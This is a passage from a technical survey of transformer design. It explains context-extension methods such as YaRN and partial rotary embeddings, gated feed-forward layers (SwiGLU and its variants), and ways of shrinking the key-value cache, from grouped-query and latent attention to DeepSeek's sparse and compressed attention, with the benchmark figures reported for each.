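YaRN also sharpens attention, because the weight can spread over more tokens in a longer text. It multiplies every query and key by 0.1 ln(s) + 1. For s = 16 this factor is 1.28, so the scores grow by a factor of 1.63. Peng and colleagues found the formula by fitting it to LLaMA models of four sizes. The factor can go into the precomputed sines and cosines, so the attention code doesn't change.

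They reported the following training costs for models with 7 billion parameters, in hours on one Nvidia A100 chip:

| Method | Extension, in tokens | Steps | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 2,000 to 16,000 | 1,000 | 640 |
| YaRN | 2,000 to 32,000 | 400 | 128 |
| YaRN | 4,000 to 64,000 | 400 | 256 |
| YaRN | 4,000 to 128,000 | 600 | 384 |

The last model was given no text longer than 64,000 tokens in this training, but its perplexity kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, where it reached 2.37. Peng and colleagues report that YaRN needs 2.5 times fewer steps and 10 times fewer tokens than earlier methods. For an extension to 32,000 tokens, the batch sizes in the two papers imply about 4.3 billion tokens for position interpolation and 0.8 billion for YaRN, which is closer to 5 times fewer.

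YaRN also hurt performance on short texts less than position interpolation did. The original LLaMA 7B scored 77.8 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text. After 400 training steps at s = 16, it scored 77.2 with YaRN and 70.2 with position interpolation. On MMLU, its score fell from 35.7 to 30.0 with YaRN and 25.9 with position interpolation. YaRN's frequency rule without the sharpening did better on MMLU, at 32.7.

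### Rotating only part of each head

If a model uses the slow pairs to match content, their rotation is a nuisance on long texts. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes about two full turns in 128,000 tokens, so a key that matches a query nearby can count against it far away. Meta raised the base to 500,000 for Llama 3, which slows the drift. Barbero and colleagues proposed to stop it. Their p-RoPE rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs and leaves the others fixed. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens and measured perplexity on two datasets:

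| Pairs rotated | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Dropping a quarter of the rotations did no harm, and the small improvement may be noise. Dropping three quarters made the model slightly worse. Yet Google rotates only the first 25% of the pairs in the global layers of Gemma 4, which attend to the whole text, as *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes. The other layers, five of every six in most Gemma 4 models, keep full rotation. They use sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on the tokens just before it.

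The test at 8,000 tokens could not show a benefit at much greater lengths, where the drift should matter more. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the 31-billion-parameter model scored 96.4 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, compared with 66.0 for Gemma 3 27B. But the two generations differ in many other ways, and the report has no ablation of partial rotation, so how much partial rotation contributed to the gain is unknown.

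Partial rotation has a clearer benefit for memory. In most Gemma 4 models, the global layers also use each unrotated key as the value. The entries that do not rotate are the same in the key and the value, so the key-value cache needs only one copy of them. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports that each global head in the 31-billion-parameter model has 512 entries, of which 128 rotate. The cache can therefore hold 512 + 128 = 640 numbers per token for each head instead of 1,024, a saving of 37.5%. In October and November 2026, a search of the main software for running such models found none that stored the shared entries only once.

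In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) went further in their global layers, rotating 64 entries per head and lowering the base to 100. Even the slowest pair then completes a turn in about 540 tokens, so every pair goes through all its angles many times in a training text of 4,096 tokens, and a longer text brings no new ones. They extended their models to 262,144 tokens without rescaling any frequency, although they trained on 8 billion more tokens at that length. Retrieval still got worse at the longest lengths. Their experiments compared head widths while keeping the number of rotated entries per head the same, and so don't measure what partial rotation contributed.

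### Leaving positions out of some layers

Some models, like SmolLM3, drop the position signal from whole layers. Kimi K3, from 2026, drops it from all its global layers. Its other layers use a running memory that favours recent tokens, like the one in Qwen3-Next.

Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, compared such designs in models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens in texts of 4,000 tokens each. Models that mixed rotary and position-free layers had a lower loss than fully rotary models even at the training length, and did better on longer texts. In a separate test of models that mixed the two kinds of head within each layer, three rotary heads to one position-free head usually worked best. More position-free heads made the models worse on long texts.

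The mixture can also lengthen the context without retraining. Liu and colleagues limited the rotary layers to the nearest 4,000 tokens, to avoid distances not seen in training, and applied only the position-free layers to the whole text. They also raised the scores in those layers as the text grew, to keep attention from spreading too thinly. This clearly beat a method that rescales frequencies. *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) provides some support, since its strongest baseline was consistently the one that alternated rotary sliding-window layers with position-free global layers.

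A position-free layer can work because the layers around it leave traces of position in the vectors, as Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*. In their simple example, a sliding-window layer averages the last 64 tokens. Its outputs for two neighbouring tokens share 63 of their 64 inputs and are very similar, while outputs more than 64 tokens apart share none. A later global layer can use this similarity to favour recent tokens. In models with up to about 350 million parameters, they found the pattern at the start of training, and it grew stronger as training went on. It also appeared when the sliding-window layers had no rotation, so the short window is enough to produce it.

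A model with only position-free global layers gets much less of this help. If each token averages everything before it, the outputs at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99% of their inputs, so the model can hardly distinguish them.

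## Gated feed-forward layers: SwiGLU

In most language models of 2025, the feed-forward sublayer has a third matrix, whose output multiplies the hidden units element by element. This version, SwiGLU, slightly lowers the loss for the same number of parameters. It became standard years before anyone explained in detail why it works.

### What the gate does

The 2017 sublayer and its replacement are

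2017: FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

SwiGLU: FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂.

The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). Swish, also known as SiLU, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Each hidden unit now computes two numbers from the token's vector, a gate score using W and a value using V, and outputs the value times the Swish of the gate score.

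Suppose two hidden units have gate scores of 2 and −2, and both have a value of 3:

| | Gate score | Value | SwiGLU output | ReLU output for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.76 × 3 = 5.28 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | −2 | 3 | −0.24 × 3 = −0.72 | 0 |

In a ReLU unit, a single score determines both whether the unit is active and how large its output is. In a gated unit, one matrix can detect a condition while the other supplies the amount to pass on. That amount can be negative. With a value of −3, the first unit's output would be −5.28, whereas a ReLU unit's output is never below zero. The gated output also grows faster. Doubling both the gate score and the value raises the first unit's output from 5.28 to 23.57, a factor of about 4.5, while doubling a positive ReLU score only doubles the output.

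### Keeping the number of parameters equal

A third matrix would make the sublayer 50% larger at the same hidden width, so a fair comparison needs a narrower hidden layer. With vectors of d numbers and a hidden width of 4d, the two matrices of the 2017 design hold 2 × d × 4d = 8d² parameters. Three matrices with hidden width h hold 3dh. The parameter counts are equal when h = 8d/3, or about 2.67d.

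Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, follow this rule. Their 7B model has d = 4,096, so 8d/3 is 10,922.7, which they round up to 11,008, the next multiple of 256. The three matrices have 135.3 million parameters per block, 0.8% more than two matrices of the old shape.

Such rounding affects speed, because chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), a design study for the open model BLOOM, at first found SwiGLU slower than the ungated alternative. Further testing showed that most of the slowdown came from the new hidden width of 5,456, which did not divide evenly among the chip's processing units. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) found a similar effect in the layer that computes vocabulary scores, which ran fastest when its dimensions were multiples of 64.

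Many later models do not match the old parameter count. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) gives 3.5d to 4d as the usual hidden width with SwiGLU. At 3.5d the three matrices hold 10.5d² parameters, 31% more than in the 2017 design, so part of any improvement in those models comes from the larger sublayer.

### Shazeer's experiment

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared five gated sublayers with three ungated ones. Each model was a variant of the base version of Google's T5, with 12 encoder and 12 decoder blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. The hidden width was 3,072 without a gate and 2,048 with one. Each model learned to fill in missing stretches of web text over 524,288 steps, or about 34 billion input tokens. Shazeer then trained each one further on a mixture of language-understanding tasks, including the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections.

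| Sublayer | Function applied to the gate score | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no gate | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU | no gate | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
| Swish | no gate | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 |
| GLU | sigmoid | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear | none | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| ReGLU | ReLU | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 |
| SwiGLU | Swish | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |
| GEGLU | GELU | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 |

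(GELU is another smooth relative of ReLU. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1.)

SwiGLU lowered the loss by 0.041 compared with ReLU, which reduced perplexity by about 4%, from 5.35 to 5.13. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance. Shazeer also trained four shorter runs of each design, in which SwiGLU's loss was 0.053 lower than ReLU's and the standard deviation for each design was between 0.003 and 0.010.

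The multiplication matters more than the choice of activation function. Swish without a gate had the highest loss of the eight designs, and the bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear outputs and applies no activation function, beat every ungated design. The losses of SwiGLU and GEGLU are too close to show which is better.

The evidence from the language tasks is weaker. Shazeer trained each model on them only once and reported the best checkpoint for each task. SwiGLU beat ReLU by 0.56 points on GLUE, 1.80 on SuperGLUE and 0.24 on SQuAD, a reading test. Earlier repeated runs of T5 had standard deviations of 0.24 on GLUE, 0.42 on SuperGLUE and 0.34 on SQuAD, so only the SuperGLUE advantage is clearly larger than the difference that might appear between two runs of the same model.

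Shazeer offered no explanation for the results: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

### The gate before transformers

The gating in SwiGLU comes from the gated linear unit (GLU), which Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*. They built their language model from convolutions, which combine each word with a fixed number of preceding words. Each layer multiplied a linear output by the sigmoid of a second linear output.

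GLU drops the tanh from an older gate, tanh(a) × sigmoid(b), so that the gradient fades less over many layers. The older gate's gradient always includes the derivative of tanh or of the sigmoid, and both are close to zero for large inputs. GLU computes a × sigmoid(b), so its gradient with respect to a is just sigmoid(b), which is close to 1 when the gate is open. The GLU models learned faster than those with the older gate.

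This argument does not explain why a gate should beat ReLU, since, as Dauphin and colleagues point out, an active ReLU unit also passes its gradient on unchanged. Yet after 100 hours of training on a dataset of nearly a billion words, the GLU model's perplexity was about 5 points lower than the ReLU model's. The sigmoid gate beat the bilinear layer by about 20 points of perplexity in the convolutional network, but the bilinear layer did better in Shazeer's transformer.

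### Adoption on small gains

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU. Touvron and colleagues took it from PaLM, saying only that they did so "to improve the performance".

Other developers tested SwiGLU and found little benefit. In the BLOOM study, models trained on 112 billion tokens averaged 42.95 on a set of language tasks with SwiGLU and 42.79 with GELU. The developers kept GELU because SwiGLU seemed slower, but after finding the cause they recommended SwiGLU for future models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports no clear gain on language tasks at 1 billion parameters. SwiGLU also needed more memory during training, because the system must keep both the gate scores and the values to calculate gradients. Falcon's developers rejected it because their chips had only 40 GB of memory. They had taken their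 training settings from GPT-3 without retuning, which may have hidden a benefit.

This small gain was enough for developers to adopt SwiGLU because it was easy to try. It changes only the inside of one sublayer, and a short training run can reveal a difference in loss. Developers could rely on repeated measurements and didn't need a theory of why it worked.

### GEGLU, squared ReLU and a test at larger scale

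Google has often used GEGLU, now usually written GeGLU. *Transformer++* lists GeGLU for Gemma 2 and SwiGLU for four other open models from 2024. The T5 v1.1 model examined in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) also uses GeGLU. Shazeer's results give no reason to prefer either GeGLU or SwiGLU.

Squared ReLU is a bigger departure because it has no separate gate. It replaces max(0, z) with max(0, z)² and needs only two matrices. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) found it with an automated search that made random changes to a transformer's program and kept the variants with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training. The search tried about 25,000 candidates, and squaring the ReLU was the most effective change it found. ReGLU reduces to squared ReLU if its two input matrices are identical, because each unit then computes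 max(0, z) × z, which equals max(0, z)². *Primer* reported that squared ReLU gave better quality than the gated variants. NVIDIA uses it in the expert layers of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a model with 31.6 billion parameters.

A later comparison at NVIDIA favoured SwiGLU. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, trained models based on the Nemotron 3 design with each function, keeping parameters and FLOP equal. Their training losses were:

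| Total parameters | Training tokens | Squared ReLU | SwiGLU | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.995 | 1.986 | 0.42% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.757 | 1.749 | 0.50% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.577 | 1.563 | 0.92% |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.468 | 1.454 | 0.99% |

In Loshchilov and Ginsburg's scaling curve, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.054, which gives SwiGLU a compute-equivalent gain over squared ReLU of about 1.10 at 4 billion parameters and 1.20 at 30 billion. The gain is scale-dependent, meaning it changes with the amount of training compute, so a test on small models alone would have underestimated it. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, so they put the net advantage at 15% to 20%.

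On text outside the training data, the reduction was 0.94% at 14 billion parameters and 0.82% at 30 billion, so the growth may not continue. The largest model was trained on most of its data at least twice, which complicates that comparison. All these models keep their vectors and matrix rows at length 1 and replace much of their attention with another kind of layer. The gain may therefore be larger or smaller in an ordinary transformer, and the result does not directly contradict *Primer*'s.

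### Limiting very large outputs

When the gate score and the value are both large, their product can be much larger. If both are 100, for example, the product is 10,000. This is a problem when training with 8-bit numbers, which save time and memory but cover a smaller range of values.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the SwiGLU in its two open models as "unconventional", because it limits large numbers and adds a residual connection. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, at Ant Group, instead make the gate grow more slowly. For positive scores z, their gate is

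z^(3/(√z + 1)) × sigmoid(z).

The exponent shrinks as z grows, so a score and value of 100 give about 350 instead of 10,000.

They compared all three versions in a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. SwiGLU and the clipped version both averaged 40.4 on the 17 reported benchmarks, and PowLU averaged 41.6. In smaller models, the loss curves of SwiGLU and PowLU almost overlapped. PowLU's benefit is mainly stability. In one of their larger 8-bit training runs, the loss spiked with SwiGLU, and clipping only delayed the spikes. The same model with SwiGLU trained smoothly in 16-bit numbers, so the instability came from combining SwiGLU with low precision.

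### Explanations from 2026

*Divine Benevolence is an x²* (Queiruga, 2026) compares the curves that layers with and without gates can produce. For a single input x, the output of a layer of ReLU units is made of straight pieces. When its gate is open, a ReGLU unit multiplies two linear functions of x, so the output of a gated layer is made of pieces of parabolas, which follow a smooth curve more closely. If each piece has width h, the error shrinks in proportion to h² with straight pieces and h³ with parabolas. Doubling the number of units therefore divides the error by four without a gate and by eight with one.

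Small networks fitted to one smooth curve matched this prediction. Their error scaled as the number of parameters to the power −2.18 without a gate and −3.12 with one. The pattern was less consistent on real data. The exponent was −0.25 without a gate and −0.39 with one for airfoil measurements, but −0.09 in both cases for California house prices. Queiruga warns that the effect may not dominate in large models, whose targets may not be smooth enough.

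Shazeer's results partly fit this account. The plain GLU, whose gate levels off at 1 instead of growing with the score, had the smallest advantage of the gated designs. But squared ReLU also produces parabolas, so by this argument it should improve at the same rate as SwiGLU. The argument therefore can't explain SwiGLU's growing lead in the NVIDIA models.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* that gates make training faster. An update that improves the prediction for one example also changes the predictions for others, especially when their gradients point in similar directions. In a very wide two-layer network, adding a gate multiplies the cosine of the angle between two examples' gradients by the cosine of the angle between the examples themselves. If these cosines are 0.5 and 0.2, the gradients' cosine drops to 0.1, so the two examples interfere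 less.

The number of training steps needed depends on the condition number, the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates at which the network's errors shrink. For n random examples with d entries each, Lyu and colleagues show that this ratio is on the order of n/d without a gate and n/d² with one. They also predict that the ungated network can lead early in training before the gated one overtakes it, and they observed this in two-layer networks. Gates also lowered the condition number in GPT-2 and in an image model. But at equal training loss, the gap between performance on training data and on new data was about the same with and without a gate.

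This account has better support in transformers than Queiruga's, but the proof covers only two-layer networks that have random inputs and parameters that barely change during training. It also compares networks of equal hidden width, so the gated one has more parameters. The GPT-2 measurements show that the condition number is lower with the gate, but they do not show how much of SwiGLU's advantage in a large language model comes from that lower condition number.

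## Smaller key-value caches: multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention

Developers adopted multi-query, grouped-query and latent attention because they shrink the key-value cache, which speeds up generation and makes long texts practical. Unlike the components described so far, which make training more stable or cheaper or lower the loss, these three barely change the cost of training, and the first two can make a model slightly worse. DeepSeek cut the cache per token by a factor of 437 between its first language model and one from September 2026.

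### Why reading memory limits generation

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for running language models, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*). It can therefore do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and any task that needs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time.

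Generating one token for one text takes about one operation per byte read from memory, because each parameter occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. The same is true of each number in the cache when every head has its own keys and values.

When a chip serves many texts at once, it reads the parameters only once for the whole batch. At about 295 texts, reading the parameters would take as long as the arithmetic done with them. But each text has its own cache, so doubling the number of texts doubles the amount of cache to read, and attention still does only one operation per byte.

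Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, had worked out the same problem seven years earlier. For texts of n tokens, vectors of d numbers and a batch of b texts, the ratio of memory access to arithmetic during generation is of the order of

n/d + 1/b.

A larger batch shrinks the second term, which comes from the parameters, but not the first, which comes from the cache. Training avoids this problem because the model processes all positions of a text together, so it reads each key once and compares it with many queries.

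### Cache size for one model

Llama 3 70B has 80 blocks, each with 64 query heads of width 128. If every query head had its own keys and values, stored as 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, the cache would need 2 × 2 × 128 × 64 × 80 = 2,621,440 bytes per token, or 2.5 MiB. (A MiB is 1,024 KiB, and a KiB is 1,024 bytes.) The table compares this with the 8 key-value heads that Llama 3 70B has, and with a single key-value head. The system has to read the cache for every new token, and the last column gives the time each read takes at one H100's memory bandwidth.

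| Key-value heads | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.5 MiB | 320 GiB | 103 ms |
| 8 | 320 KiB | 40 GiB | 13 ms |
| 1 | 40 KiB | 5 GiB | 1.6 ms |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so if every query head had its own keys and values, the cache for a single text of this length would fill more than four H100s, not counting the 140 GB of parameters.

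The cache matters at much shorter lengths when the system serves many texts together. In a batch of 32, Llama 3 70B reads more cache than parameters once each text exceeds about 13,000 tokens. With standard multi-head attention, this would happen at about 1,700 tokens.

### Multi-query attention

Shazeer kept all the query heads but had them share a single set of keys and values. Each head still compares its own queries with the shared keys, so it averages the shared values with different weights from the other heads. With eight heads, the cache shrinks by a factor of eight.

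Using fewer or narrower heads is a simpler way to save the same memory. Shazeer compared the two approaches in an English–German translation model with 211 million parameters and a language model with 192 million. He enlarged the feed-forward layers in each variant to offset the parameters removed from attention, so its total matched the baseline's.

| Query heads | Key-value heads | Head width | Relative cache | Loss, translation | Perplexity, language model |
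|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 128 | 8 | 1.424 | 29.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 128 | 1 | 1.439 | 30.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 1.513 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 1 | 1.488 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 1 | 1.480 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 128 | 1 | 1.518 | 31.2 |

Multi-query attention performed slightly worse than standard multi-head attention but clearly better than every other model with an equally small cache. The loss was hard to see in translation quality. With beam search, multi-query attention scored 28.5 BLEU on the test set, compared with 28.4 for multi-head attention.

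Multi-query attention cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training time barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token. It would therefore look slightly harmful when measured by compute-equivalent gain, which counts only training, even though it made this decoder twelve times faster.

Multi-query attention also made training unstable in larger models. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several T5 Large models with it from scratch. All of them had frequent loss spikes, and they diverged as soon as they were fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs.

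### Grouped-query attention and the conversion of trained models

Ainslie and colleagues at Google proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise that divides the query heads into groups, each sharing one set of keys and values. With one group it is the same as multi-query attention, and with as many groups as heads it is ordinary attention. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads in 8 groups of 8.

Ainslie and colleagues also showed how to convert an existing model. Each head computes its keys by multiplying each token's vector by the head's key matrix. The conversion replaces the key matrices in a group with their average, and does the same with the value matrices. The queries were trained to work with the old keys, so the model then needs further training on the original data. They used 5% of the original number of training steps, which took about 600 chip-days on Google's TPUv3 chips for the largest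 T5 model. Increasing this to 10% brought little further improvement.

Averaging worked better than keeping the first head of each group, and both worked better than starting with random matrices. A grouped-query model performed reasonably well right after averaging, but a multi-query model was useless until it had trained further.

The table gives the time per example and the average score over five summarization tasks, one translation task and one question-answering task. XXL is the largest T5 model.

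| Model | Attention | Seconds per example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL | Full heads | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5 XXL, converted | 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| T5 XXL, converted | Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5 Large | Full heads | 0.37 | 46.0 |

With eight groups, the converted model was more than five times faster than the original and scored only 0.1 points lower. The multi-query model was slightly faster than that but scored 0.6 points below the original. Both converted models were faster and scored higher than the smaller T5 Large.

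Ainslie and colleagues chose eight groups because going from one group to eight slowed the model only slightly, while adding more groups slowed it more. Eight groups also suit large models, which run on several chips at once. The usual way of dividing the work copies a single key-value head to every chip, which wastes much of the saving. With eight key-value heads, each of eight chips can hold a different one.

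Ainslie and colleagues did not train a grouped-query model of this size from scratch, so they could not tell whether conversion lowers quality compared with training from scratch. They tested only encoder–decoder models, and they warn that the usual score for summaries, which counts overlap with a reference summary, is a flawed measure. But their conversion shows that an engineer can replace part of the attention sublayer in a finished model with a twentieth of the original training.

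### Latent attention: store a summary, rebuild the rest

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its V2 model in 2024 and kept it in V3. Unlike grouped-query attention, which makes several heads share keys and values, latent attention lets every head have its own. It stores only a short vector from which the model can compute all the keys and values.

In DeepSeek-V3, each token's vector h has 7,168 numbers, and each block has 128 heads of width 128, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Leaving out the position signal for now, the calculation has two steps. The model first compresses h into a latent vector c of 512 numbers:

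c = Dh.

It then computes the key and value for each head i from c:

kᵢ = Uᵢc and vᵢ = Vᵢc.

D, Uᵢ and Vᵢ are learned matrices. The keys and values of all heads together contain 32,768 numbers, but the cache holds only the 512 in c. The compression limits how much the heads' keys can differ, because they all depend on the same 512 numbers.

Done literally, this would save memory and waste arithmetic, since the model would have to rebuild the keys and values of every earlier token each time it generated a new one. It can avoid this by changing the order of multiplication. The score for a query qᵢ is

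qᵢ · (Uᵢc) = (Uᵢᵀqᵢ) · c.

The left side applies the matrix to every stored vector, while the right side applies it once to the query, which the model can then compare with the stored vectors directly. The two sides are equal, as they would be with ordinary numbers. If c is 2, U is 3 and q is 5, then 5 × (3 × 2) and (5 × 3) × 2 are both 30.

Similarly, the weighted average of the rebuilt values equals the weighted average of the latent vectors, multiplied once by Vᵢ. Engineers call this absorption because the key matrices merge into the query calculation and the value matrices into the output calculation, as *LIMINAL* (2025) describes.

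After absorption, all 128 heads compare their queries with the same stored vector, so during generation latent attention is a form of multi-query attention with one very wide key-value head. During training, each head still has its own keys and values.

### Why rotary positions need their own key

Absorption fails if the keys carry rotary positions. RoPE puts a rotation R between the query and the key, and R depends on the distance between the two tokens. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the score becomes

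qᵢ · R(n − m)Uᵢc.

The model can no longer apply Uᵢᵀ to the query once and reuse the result, because the rotation between Uᵢᵀ and the query is different for every earlier token. It would have to go back to rebuilding all the keys.

DeepSeek's solution is to leave these keys unrotated and add a small extra one for position. The model computes this key, which has 64 numbers, directly from h, rotates it and shares it among all heads. Each head has a matching rotated query. The full score is

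(qᵢ · kᵢ + qᵢᴿ · kᴿ) / √(128 + 64),

where R marks the rotated parts. The first product can use absorption, and the second needs no rebuilding, because the cache holds the rotated key itself. When DeepSeek extended V3's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, it applied YaRN only to this small key.

### The cache and the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3

Each of DeepSeek-V3's 61 blocks stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 576 × 2 × 61 = 70,272 bytes per token, or 8.6 GiB for 131,072 tokens. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that ordinary keys and values for all 128 heads would take 57 times as much memory.

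*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's cache with those of two grouped-query models. Qwen2.5 72B uses 327,680 bytes per token, or 4.7 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.1 405B uses 516,096, or 7.3 times as much. Part of the difference comes from the number of blocks, since the Llama model has 126. Per block, both grouped-query models store 2,048 numbers for each token, 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

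Latent attention also makes better use of the chip. For every stored token, each head does about 2 × 576 operations to compute the token's score and 2 × 512 to add the token to the weighted average. For 128 heads, that is 278,528 operations on 1,152 bytes, or about 242 per byte, compared with 8 for grouped-query attention with eight queries per key-value head. The H100's balance point is 295 operations per byte, so latent attention comes close to using the chip's arithmetic and memory bandwidth equally. It does over four times as much arithmetic per head as ordinary attention of width 128, but it does so on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, waiting for data from memory.

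For a single text the benefit is smaller, because the parameters still have to be read from memory. In *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, Geens and Verhelst (2025) estimated the speed of one attention layer on simulated chips. The layer was still limited by memory on every commercial chip they considered, but much less so than a layer with full heads, and it slowed down less as the cache grew. They also point out that the best way to do the absorption depends on the chip. An engineer can multiply the query and key matrices together in advance, but in DeepSeek-V3 the product has 786,432 numbers per head, compared with 262,144 in the two separate matrices.

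### Does latent attention cost quality?

According to Raschka, grouped-query attention performed worse than multi-head attention in DeepSeek's tests for V2, while latent attention performed slightly better. Ainslie and colleagues had found almost no loss from grouping, and Raschka notes that grouped-query and multi-head attention also performed comparably in Meta's tests for Llama 2. The results may differ because of the tasks and models used, since a summarization score can miss differences that an exam would show.

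The advantage over full heads is harder to explain, because a compressed set of keys and values can't express anything that a full set could not. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, suspect that the separate rotary key is responsible, and note that DeepSeek reported no ablation of it. In Barbero and colleagues' models, however, leaving some pairs unrotated improved perplexity by less than 1%. Each head in DeepSeek's design also compares 192 numbers instead of 128, which may help by making its scores more precise. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

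There is enough evidence to say that latent attention need not make a model worse, but most of it comes from the company that invented the method. Latent attention is more complicated to implement than grouped-query attention, which may have put off some developers. As with grouped-query attention, researchers have looked for ways to convert existing models to use it, for example in *Towards Economical Inference* (2025).

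### Caching fewer tokens in most layers

Grouped-query and latent attention still store data for every token in every block, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. DeepSeek-V3's cache would take about 70 GB for a million tokens, nearly all the memory of an H100 GPU. Many developers now also limit how many blocks cache the whole text.

Google's Gemma 3 uses sliding-window attention in five of every six blocks, with a window of 1,024 tokens. For a text of 131,072 tokens, six ordinary blocks would store 6 × 131,072 = 786,432 sets of keys and values. Gemma 3's six blocks store 131,072 + 5 × 1,024 = 136,192, a 5.8-fold reduction. The earlier Gemma 2 had a window of 4,096 tokens in every second block, which reduced the cache by slightly less than half. Raschka reports that the windows hardly affected the quality of predictions in Google's tests. But Mistral, a French developer,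 seems to have dropped sliding windows from its Small 3.1 model. Raschka speculates that they save memory without necessarily making the model respond faster.

Other models, like Qwen3-Next, replace attention in most blocks with a running memory, so only the remaining blocks need a growing cache. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that such mixtures have become more common in recent releases.

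Serving software can save memory without any change to the model. Older systems reserved space for the longest text a user might produce and wasted 60% to 80% of the cache memory, according to Singh. Allocating small blocks of memory as the text grows reduces the waste to below 4%. Storing each cached number in fewer bits also saves memory, usually with little loss of quality as long as each number keeps at least about 4 bits. These savings multiply those from changes to the architecture.

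### DeepSeek's sparse attention

DeepSeek took another approach in V3.2, released in 2025. DeepSeek Sparse Attention keeps every token in the cache but lets each new token draw on only a limited number of earlier ones. A small extra component, the indexer, chooses them. It has its own short queries and keys, and gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σₕ wₜₕ max(0, qₜₕ · Kₛ).

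The sum runs over the indexer's heads, and the weights w depend on the current token. The model then applies ordinary softmax attention to the k tokens with the highest scores. Unlike a sliding window, the selection can reach any part of the text, and if the model skips a token at one step, it can still select it later.

The method reduces arithmetic and memory reads but not storage, since any token might be needed later. The indexer must also score the whole text for every new token. Each score takes little computation, but the number of scores grows with the length of the text. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, explain that at a million tokens both cache size and computation remained a problem, even with latent and sparse attention.

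### What DeepSeek uses in 2026

DeepSeek's 2026 models no longer use latent attention in its original form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that accept texts of a million tokens. It lists mixture of experts and multi-token prediction among the parts kept from V3, but not latent attention. The models instead alternate two new kinds of attention layer that merge neighbouring tokens.

Compressed sparse attention turns every four tokens into one cache entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each is a weighted average of eight tokens, with learned weights. An indexer then selects which entries each new token may use. Heavily compressed attention merges far more tokens into each entry, leaving few enough entries for the model to attend to all of them. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter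 most for the next prediction.

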